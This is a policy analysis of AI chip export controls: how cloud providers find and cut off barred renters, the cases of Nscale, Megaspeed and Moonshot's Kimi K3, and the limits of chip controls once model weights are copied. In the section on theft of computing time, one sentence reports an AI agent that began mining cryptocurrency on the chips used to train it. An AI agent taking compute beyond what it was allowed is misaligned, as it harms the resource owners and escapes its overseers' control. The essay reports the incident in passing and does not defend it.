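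How much the customer loses depends on what it has copied elsewhere. Developers save their progress regularly during training in case a machine fails. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it out of the data centre in about 27 minutes. The other data needed to resume training could make the copy several times larger, but a developer that sends out a copy every day would lose at most a day's work, and could carry on if it found similar chips elsewhere. A cut-off does most damage when it comes without warning and chips are scarce.

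### Subsidiaries and resellers

A subsidiary is usually the easier of the two to trace, since company registers often name its owner. A provider that finds a Singapore company paying for thousands of chips can look up its parent, and the parent's parent. Tracing becomes difficult when the owners are private individuals or the chain passes through places that keep their registers secret.

A reseller rents capacity and rents it out again, so the provider's records contain the reseller's name instead of the user's. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000, through a Chinese intermediary, on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The purchase was small and apparently lawful. It came to light only because Chinese public bodies publish their tenders, so a private company's purchase would have left no such record.

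Larger resellers were also looking for chips in November 2026. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reports that a major Chinese cloud company had discussed reserving Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington tightened its rules. A foreign provider that agreed to this would know it was serving a Chinese cloud company but might know nothing about that company's customers.

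In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their ultimate owners, and to report large training runs by foreigners. It had not completed the rule when President Biden left office a year later. Providers still largely decided for themselves how far to investigate their customers.

### ByteDance's chips in Norway

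The best-documented large rental is between Nscale, a British provider, and Spring, a Singapore company. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a $105 million loan agreement that Nscale filed with American regulators. The loan paid for 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Glomfjord in Norway, and the agreement refers to a cloud services contract with Spring.

The agreement and Nscale's prospectus document the chips and the contract, but neither mentions ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. That connection depends on reporting by the *Financial Times*, which identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary and said the arrangement was legal. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. What ByteDance did with the chips is not public.

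This was a lot of computing power, but not enough for a frontier training run in a reasonable time. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 2,304 B200s would need about 18 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which Heim and Egan wanted providers to check their customers. Their scheme might therefore never have required Nscale to find out who owned Spring.

It would be surprising if Nscale did not know, since few companies sign a deal that will supply most of their revenue without finding out who will be paying. Nscale has since made more deals of this kind. The *Financial Times* puts its leases to Chinese companies at about $3 billion, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) adds that Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, is to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing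 Agreements* (2026) reports that the deals are at different stages, so the total does not measure computing already supplied.

Cutting off ByteDance would be expensive for Nscale. Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*, reports that Nscale now needs an American licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. A Chinese financial news item, 中财网's *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026), says that $332 million of loans from the Australian bank Macquarie are tied to this business, and that the bank can demand early repayment if export controls end it. Nscale says it has enough cash and could find other customers. It also has contracts worth billions of dollars with Microsoft and Anthropic, so losing ByteDance should hurt it less than it would have in 2025.

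### Megaspeed and Apex

Nvidia approved the Singapore provider Megaspeed within four days of its creation in 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The quick approval left little time to learn who would be using the chips.

Reuters has since reviewed Megaspeed's internal records. Its report, published by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), describes 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth a combined US$13.3 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The total doesn't measure sales because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, according to *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters list of the largest deals published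 by The Straits Times.

Some of the biggest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Two from March 2025 are amendments to a contract for computing services that runs until March 2028, and they cover 1,055 computing systems and $3.64 billion.

Comparing the entries gives a better idea of the arrangement than adding them up. In July 2025 Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, recorded an $804 million order for 249 modules of GB300 chips. A $1.1 billion agreement listed among the Apex deals adds 44,820 petaflops of computing, a petaflop being a thousand trillion operations a second:

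44,820 ÷ 249 = 180

A standard rack of 72 GB300 chips has a 16-bit speed of 180 petaflops, so the agreement with Apex was probably for the same racks that Speedmatrix had ordered. Speedmatrix also ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and one of the Apex agreements is for 2,248 modules. If both matches are right, and each H200 server held the usual eight chips, these contracts assigned about 36,000 chips to a subsidiary of Alibaba. The matches would also mean that the $13.3 billion counts some of the same hardware twice, when Megaspeed bought it and again when it rented it out.

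Apex seems to have been more than an ordinary renter. The entries from March 2025 work out to about $3.4 million per system, slightly more than the $3.2 million that Speedmatrix later agreed to pay for each GB300 module. If the systems were similar, Apex was advancing roughly the full price of the hardware. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) adds that Speedmatrix had pledged computer equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. A customer that finances the chips and can claim equipment if the provider fails has a much stronger position than one that rents by the hour.

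The records do not name the end users, and they contain no evidence of remote access from China or of hardware arriving there. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or whether Megaspeed obtained any licences it needed. About $300 million of the cloud agreements were between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, so for that business the Malaysian company's customer list might have shown only its sister company.

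McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies, which was generally lawful before November 2026. American investigators also suspect that it sent chips to China, which would have required a licence. Bloomberg has found that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, but that link does not prove that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

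The government acted slowly. It opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list. Yet the following month, Speedmatrix placed the order for 249 GB300 modules with Aivres, a Californian server builder with ownership ties to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. It is unknown whether Aivres delivered the modules, but Nvidia's refusal to sell did not stop Megaspeed from looking for another supplier.

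On 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. BIS will now refuse licences to supply the companies by default, which restricts the hardware they can get in future but does not disable what they already have.

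Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use all legal avenues to challenge the listing. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. Nvidia says it complies with export controls, is cooperating with congressional investigations, and does not plan to sell to Aivres.

### Nvidia's quota

Nvidia has reportedly tried to limit Chinese rentals without identifying particular customers, by requiring providers to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese companies. The *Financial Times* reported the requirement, citing five people. According to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026), Nvidia's staff gave the instruction verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. The limit covered customers worldwide,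 and Nvidia's sales and regional teams were checking compliance, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам* (2026).

A percentage quota only weakly limits how much computing Chinese companies can rent. A provider with 100,000 chips could rent them 49,000, slightly more than the 48,000 H100s in Heim and Egan's frontier training run. It could rent them even more without exceeding the quota if it attracted more American customers. The quota also depends on providers knowing which customers are Chinese, and the sales teams that check customers' answers have an incentive to accept them because rejecting them could lose a sale.

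Some sellers of Nvidia's chips soon went further and told providers they would supply nothing if any of the resulting capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report described in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. A ban is easier to understand than a quota, but the seller still has to identify customers hidden behind a reseller.

The market's response suggests that providers can replace Chinese customers, at some cost. Thousands of B300 chips went on sale after the new American rule took effect, many of them intended for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres began to look for American customers, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. A provider that can find new customers at 7% less has a fairly good reason to obey the rule, though one that borrowed heavily, relying on a single Chinese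 contract, may not.

### When providers have ended service

Cloud companies have cut off customers for many reasons, including sanctions, war and bad publicity. These cases show what happens once a provider has decided to act.

| Customer and provider | Time before the cut-off | What ended | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli military's Unit 8200, Microsoft (2025) | Seven weeks after a newspaper investigation | Some storage and AI services | The unit had reportedly moved its data already |
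| Nayara Energy in India, Microsoft (2025) | Four days after EU sanctions | Email and office software | Microsoft restored the services after eight days |
| Parler, Amazon (2021) | Four days after the attack on the US Capitol | All hosting | Parler returned with another host after five weeks |
| Russian businesses, Microsoft (2022–24) | About two years after the invasion of Ukraine | Dozens of cloud products, according to a distributor | Customers had had two years to find replacements |

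The Israeli case is the most useful evidence of what a provider can learn. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then ordered another review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

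Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's files. Its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, contained evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's story, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. These records were enough to act on once someone had told the company what to look for, but not enough to reveal the problem beforehand.

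The cut-off was also incomplete. The publicity that led Microsoft to act gave the unit time to move its data. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and had planned to transfer it to Amazon. Microsoft continued to provide the Israeli military with other services.

Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, had no such warning before its staff lost access to their email and Microsoft's messaging software on 22 July 2025. The company went to court in Delhi six days later, and Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July. Microsoft was clearly able to disconnect a customer, but it did not keep Nayara cut off for long. The case also shows why foreign governments worry about depending on American providers.

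After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, cloud providers were quicker to refuse new Russian customers than to cut off existing ones. Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia within about ten days, and Amazon stopped accepting new cloud customers from Russia and Belarus a few days later, but both continued to serve many existing customers. In March 2024, the Russian distributor Softline reported that Microsoft would soon withdraw dozens of cloud products from business customers because of new EU sanctions, and then that Microsoft had postponed the date. A provider that refuses a new customer loses only potential revenue, but expelling an existing one means breaking a contract and disrupting a business.

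Parler, an American social network, needed only ordinary servers, which many companies can supply. A developer that lost thousands of connected AI chips would have far fewer alternative suppliers, so its exclusion could last longer. But none of the customers in the table was training a large AI model. Because the provider already knew whom it was serving in every case, these cases are good evidence that providers can disconnect a known customer, but no evidence that they can find one that hides its identity.

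### Theft of computing time

Some people use chips without ever becoming customers. They steal a password or exploit a software flaw to run programs on someone else's chips, most often to mine cryptocurrency. Intruders who use only idle chips are the hardest to notice, because the owner loses nothing but some electricity.

Thieves have taken advantage of this. Intruders broke into European research computers in 2020 and in one case set their mining software to run only at night, according to the security team of the research network EGI. Alibaba's pooled chips, described earlier, were busy 48% of the time on average. An intruder who stopped whenever customers returned could in principle have used much of the remaining capacity without delaying anyone.

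Cloud rental also hides the loss, because a thief with a stolen password can rent additional machines on the victim's account without slowing the victim's own programs. The victim discovers the theft from the bill. At $5 an hour each, 64 H100s running from Friday evening to Sunday evening would add about $15,000. An automatic spending alert should catch this within hours, but without one the victim might not find out until the end of the month.

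A thief can also deceive the provider directly. American prosecutors charged Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, with cheating two cloud companies in 2021 out of more than $3.5 million of computing. He used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, and he pleaded guilty in 2024. He had opened accounts in several names and persuaded the companies to give him more capacity and let him pay later. They asked about his unusual use and unpaid bills, but he put off their questions, and it took them months to stop him.

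Owners sometimes notice theft of computing power through network traffic rather than lost capacity. In 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent seven months exploiting Ray, a program for managing AI clusters. Alibaba researchers have described an AI agent that began mining cryptocurrency on the chips they were using to train it. They found out from firewall alerts about suspicious connections.

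Rivalry does limit how much chip time a thief can take before someone notices. Nobody could steal the use of 48,000 chips for the 60-day training run unobserved, because the owner would have nothing left to sell and an unpaid bill of about $350 million. Stealing the use of a few dozen chips for a weekend is much easier, and would be more than enough to remove the safety features from a published model.

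### What auditors could test

The cases leave little doubt that a provider can cut off a customer it has identified and wants to drop. Outsiders can't tell how often providers fail to identify a barred company, because they hear only about the failures that journalists or investigators uncover. The public learned from a newspaper that ByteDance was Nscale's customer, even though ByteDance provided three-quarters of Nscale's revenue.

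Auditors could use test purchases to measure how often providers' checks fail. They would set up companies with concealed Chinese ownership, try to rent more chips than the rules allow, and record which providers asked the right questions. If 20 attempts with a representative sample of providers were all blocked, the auditors could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in seven such attempts would succeed. They would have to repeat the tests with resellers, who may be less careful than the companies that own the chips.

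They could also check whether providers had disclosed all their customers by accounting for every chip-hour. Nscale's 2,304 chips supply 1,658,880 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If identified customers used 1.2 million and the machines' own records showed 200,000 idle, the remaining 259,000 would equal 360 chips working all month for someone the provider had not named. That is more B200s than the November 2026 rule allows a data centre to rent to barred companies without a licence. The records must come from the machines themselves, because a dishonest provider could report the missing hours as idle. Electricity meters offer a check on this, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones.

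For Megaspeed, the most useful evidence would be serial numbers and login records. Inspectors could check for missing chips by comparing the serial numbers in its data centres with its orders. The 249 GB300 racks alone would draw around 32 megawatts when busy, so the landlord's electricity records should show whether they ever ran. Login and network records, together with Apex's contracts, could show who used them. If the users were Alibaba's model developers, Megaspeed would have been renting chips to a Chinese company. The argument about renting would no longer matter if the racks were missing, because somebody else would have the chips.

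An auditor could test how quickly a provider can cut off a renter by renting several hundred chips under a false name, starting a training run, and asking the provider to end it without warning the supposed customer. The auditor would measure how long it took for the last chip to stop and how much of the model they had copied out by then.

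## What exclusion achieves once the software has been copied

A provider that cuts off a renter gets its chips back, but the renter may leave with a copy of a finished model. The copy is useless without hardware to run it, so governments can limit how many people it serves by restricting access to chips, even if they cannot stop anyone from copying the model. They have much less power over someone who needs to run only one copy.

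### The chips that one copy needs

Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the largest models that anyone can download. Moonshot launched it in July 2026 and published the weights later that month. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, lists 2.8 trillion weights. K3 uses only about 104 billion of them to produce each token, but the next token may need different ones, so a fast service keeps all 2.8 trillion in its chips' memory.

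Most of the weights take up 4 bits, or half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

The cloud company Spheron gives the file's actual size as 1,560 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists several components that Moonshot did not compress to 4 bits, including the attention layers and the part that processes images.

An Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to vLLM (2026), the team behind a free program for running language models. Six B300s could hold the file, but the practical minimum is a standard server of eight, which leaves room for users' contexts. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the older B200, which has less memory, can run K3 only in groups of at least 16.

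Extra chips add little speed for a single user. The vLLM team measured 111 tokens a second on eight GB300s (B300s paired with Nvidia's own processors) and 118 on sixteen. Adding a small helper model, which predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check, raised the speed on eight chips to 331. The helper is free to download, so a user with few chips can get most of the available speed by copying more software.

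A very patient user might not need AI chips. Running K3 requires reading at least 52 gigabytes of weights for each token, so an ordinary server with 2,000 gigabytes of memory that reads 500 gigabytes a second could in principle generate up to nine tokens a second. That is about as fast as one person reads, though far too slow for a public service.

### Serving a million people

Suppose a company wants to offer K3 to a million people a day. As in the earlier example, each asks for 20 answers of 500 tokens. The average load is:

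1,000,000 × 20 × 500 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 116,000 tokens a second

If demand in the busiest hours is twice the average, the company needs enough chips to handle about 231,000 tokens a second. The number of chips depends on which chip it uses and how long the questions are.

OpenZeka, a hardware vendor, sent 64 short requests at once to a server with eight B300s and got about 1,800 tokens a second, or 225 per chip. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* reports tests with requests from software agents, which typically had inputs of 64,000 tokens. Sixteen GB300s handled 36 of these requests at once, while 32 H200s handled only four.

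| Requests | Chips tested | Tokens per second, each chip | Chips for a million daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 B300s | 225 | 1,030 |
| Long | 16 GB300s | 91.3 | 2,500 |
| Long | 32 H200s | 3.54 | 65,000 |

The H200 result matters because the United States will now consider allowing sales of the H200 to China, while its presumption is still to refuse sales of the GB300. Some of the gap comes from software, however. Nvidia ran the H200s without a helper model, so better programming could probably reduce the 65,000 considerably.

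The other estimates are uncertain too. Batching works better on large systems, and the vLLM team reports more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip on GB300s configured for high throughput. If those are all output tokens, about 120 chips could serve the million users, though each answer would arrive more slowly. But K3 generates a lot of reasoning before it answers, and if an answer took 2,000 tokens instead of 500, every figure in the table would be four times as high.

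Published speeds can mislead in this kind of calculation. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) puts the GB300 at 8,047 tokens a second, but that figure appears to include the tokens users send as well as those they receive, and with long inputs nearly all the tokens are input.

On the short-request figures, a company with one eight-chip server could serve about 7,800 people a day, less than 1% of the million. Limiting a company to one server would thus prevent it from running a mass service. The same limit would do little to hinder a military laboratory or a criminal group, which could run 64 requests at a time, day and night, with the same model that everyone else has.

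If requests arrived evenly, the 2,000 smuggled chips in the earlier example could serve about 38 million people with a 70-gigabyte model, while 2,000 B300s running K3 could serve about 3.9 million. Chip controls limit large models much more than small ones, at least until developers produce small models that do the same work.

### What happens when the owner of a model runs short

Moonshot can copy K3 as often as it likes, but it still ran out of computing capacity. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that the company suspended new subscriptions shortly after the launch because it had more users than its computers could serve.

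Moonshot seems to have been willing to pay a great deal for more computing power. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes financing documents seen by Bloomberg. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang for $64.8 million, which Bloomberg estimated was about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. The servers' owner, which describes itself as a drone distributor, had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner.

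If the documents are accurate, the servers could serve K3 to about 250,000 people a day, assuming short requests and eight chips in each server. At American prices, the same money would have bought enough capacity to serve more than a million. Export controls would then have kept Moonshot from serving most of its potential customers, even though it still had the model.

Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, reported on 6 November that Moonshot also wanted to use Nvidia chips in Europe remotely, which American law did not yet restrict. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, it was mainly interested in running models but also asked about clusters for training.

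Another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, has turned to chips that Washington cannot withhold. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek cannot buy the computing it needs for its models, and that Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove what its chips can do. They expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

DeepSeek already serves many of its customers this way. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the company's figures for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, answers typically began after 0.28 seconds and then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

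On 1 December DeepSeek published its production code for running AI models on Huawei's Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes. Other Chinese companies can now use the code without repeating DeepSeek's work. They still have to obtain the Huawei chips, which are as rival as Nvidia's, so the code will help most if Huawei can make enough of them.

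### What a renter keeps

A company that rents chips for training needs them only until the model is finished, which may not take long. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion weights. Its developers planned the main training run around 512 B200s for about 70 days, or about 860,000 chip-hours, which would cost $4.3 million at $5 per chip-hour. Copying the finished model out of the data centre would take less than half an hour, as in the earlier example.

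The November 2026 rule lets a data centre rent up to 333 B200s to barred companies without a licence, and a Chinese company could complete such a run on that many chips in about 108 days. A company that was already renting 512 when the rule took effect could have finished within the 90 days that BIS gave data centres to apply for licences.

A provider could watch for a very large file leaving its building, but encrypted model weights look much like the encrypted backups that developers make during training. To keep the weights from leaving, the provider would have to prevent customers from making any outside backups, and many lawful customers would refuse that restriction.

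### The disputed origins of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 would be a good test of rented training, but no one has established which chips Moonshot used. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) likewise reports the American claim that Moonshot combined purchased systems with time rented on foreign clouds.

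Kratsios's wording leaves open whether the chips in Thailand trained K3, a different model or none. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), does not name the training hardware and mentions Nvidia's H20 only in connection with tests of the finished model. The alleged rental of the Qingyang servers began after K3 came out, so it cannot explain how Moonshot trained the original K3.

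The legal position also depends on how Moonshot got access. Buying GB300s would have required an American licence, but renting them in Thailand was generally lawful at the time. Stanciuc reports that Kratsios did not coordinate his post with the Commerce Department, which began reviewing foreign rentals a few days later.

Taking away the chips that trained K3, whichever they were, would not disable any copy of it now. Moonshot released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The American rule on renting took effect two weeks later.

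### A promise not to move the weights

The January 2026 rule on selling H200-class chips to China is meant to address this problem by contract. Under one of its conditions, weights trained on rented chips may go only to parties named in the licence application or approved by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Read literally, this condition would stop a renter from publishing its model, because publication transfers the weights to everyone. That would seriously restrict companies like Moonshot that release their models openly. But the condition applies only when the recipient or an end user rents out computing, so a Chinese developer that bought H200s and kept them for its own work would not have to make this promise about weights.

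Enforcement would be difficult even where the promise applies. BIS says it will routinely check exporters' certifications, but a weights file contains no reliable record of the chips that produced it. A developer could also train a model partly on licensed H200s and partly on Huawei chips, then dispute whether the promise covers that model. If BIS proved a violation, it could refuse further licences, but it could not get the weights back.

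### Buying answers

A developer can learn from another company's model without obtaining its weights or renting the company's chips. In a process called distillation, the developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the weights of its own model until that model gives similar answers. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but many companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build a competing model.

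Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this too. He said it had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, using a "sophisticated internal platform" and switching between access methods to avoid detection. He distinguished this from legitimate distillation, which he considered fair.

The accusation is plausible but hard to assess from K3's performance. In Moonshot's own results, K3 is close to Claude Fable 5 on many tests. It scored 81.2 against Fable's 86.6 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult programming tasks, and 91.2 against 88.0 on BrowseComp, which tests web research. Two good models could get similar scores even if neither had learned from the other. Anthropic's account records would be much better evidence, particularly if they showed how many answers Moonshot had collected and on what subjects.

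Answers are cheap compared with training. At K3's published price of $15 per million output tokens, a million 2,000-token answers would cost $30,000. At the speed OpenZeka measured, generating them would take about 2,500 chip-hours on the seller's B300s. The buyer benefits from that computing without possessing or renting a chip, and can use the answers to train any number of models.

The buyer still needs its own chips. Distillation works best on a model that already has broad knowledge, which takes a large training run to acquire. Someone without the hardware to train a model of K3's size could use bought answers to improve a smaller model, but not to produce K3 directly.

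A company selling answers can exclude people more easily in one respect than a company renting out chips, because it can read the questions. It can look for accounts that send thousands of similar requests, or withhold its model's full reasoning. But a determined buyer can spread its questions over many accounts, and the seller risks blocking honest customers who use the model heavily. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can stop others from generating answers with it on their own chips.

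### Whether new models restore the advantage

Supporters of chip controls can reply that a copied model does not improve by itself. If the best models keep needing the most computing, as Sastry and colleagues expect, a company that obtains this year's best model will fall behind again unless it has the chips to train next year's.

This reply weakens as developers learn to get the same result with less computing. Moonshot estimates that its new designs and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing into performance, though the next improvement may not be as large.

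If such improvements did continue, the number of chips needed for a fixed level of performance would fall quickly. After n improvements of the same size, a result that once took 48,000 H100s for 60 days, as in Heim and Egan's example, would take:

48,000 ÷ 2.5ⁿ chips

That is 19,200 H100s after one improvement, about 3,100 after three, and 492 after five. The last figure is below the 757 H100s that the November rule lets a foreign data centre rent to barred companies without a licence.

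Greater efficiency may not close the gap between leaders and followers, because Moonshot has published the main design changes behind K3, and its American competitors can use them on far larger clusters.

Falling hardware requirements are more worrying if officials want to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, such as helping someone design a weapon. A published model with that ability keeps it even if a better model exists elsewhere, and becomes easier to run as hardware improves. K3 needs at least sixteen B200s but only eight of the newer B300s, and a future chip with more memory could reduce the number again without any change to the weights.
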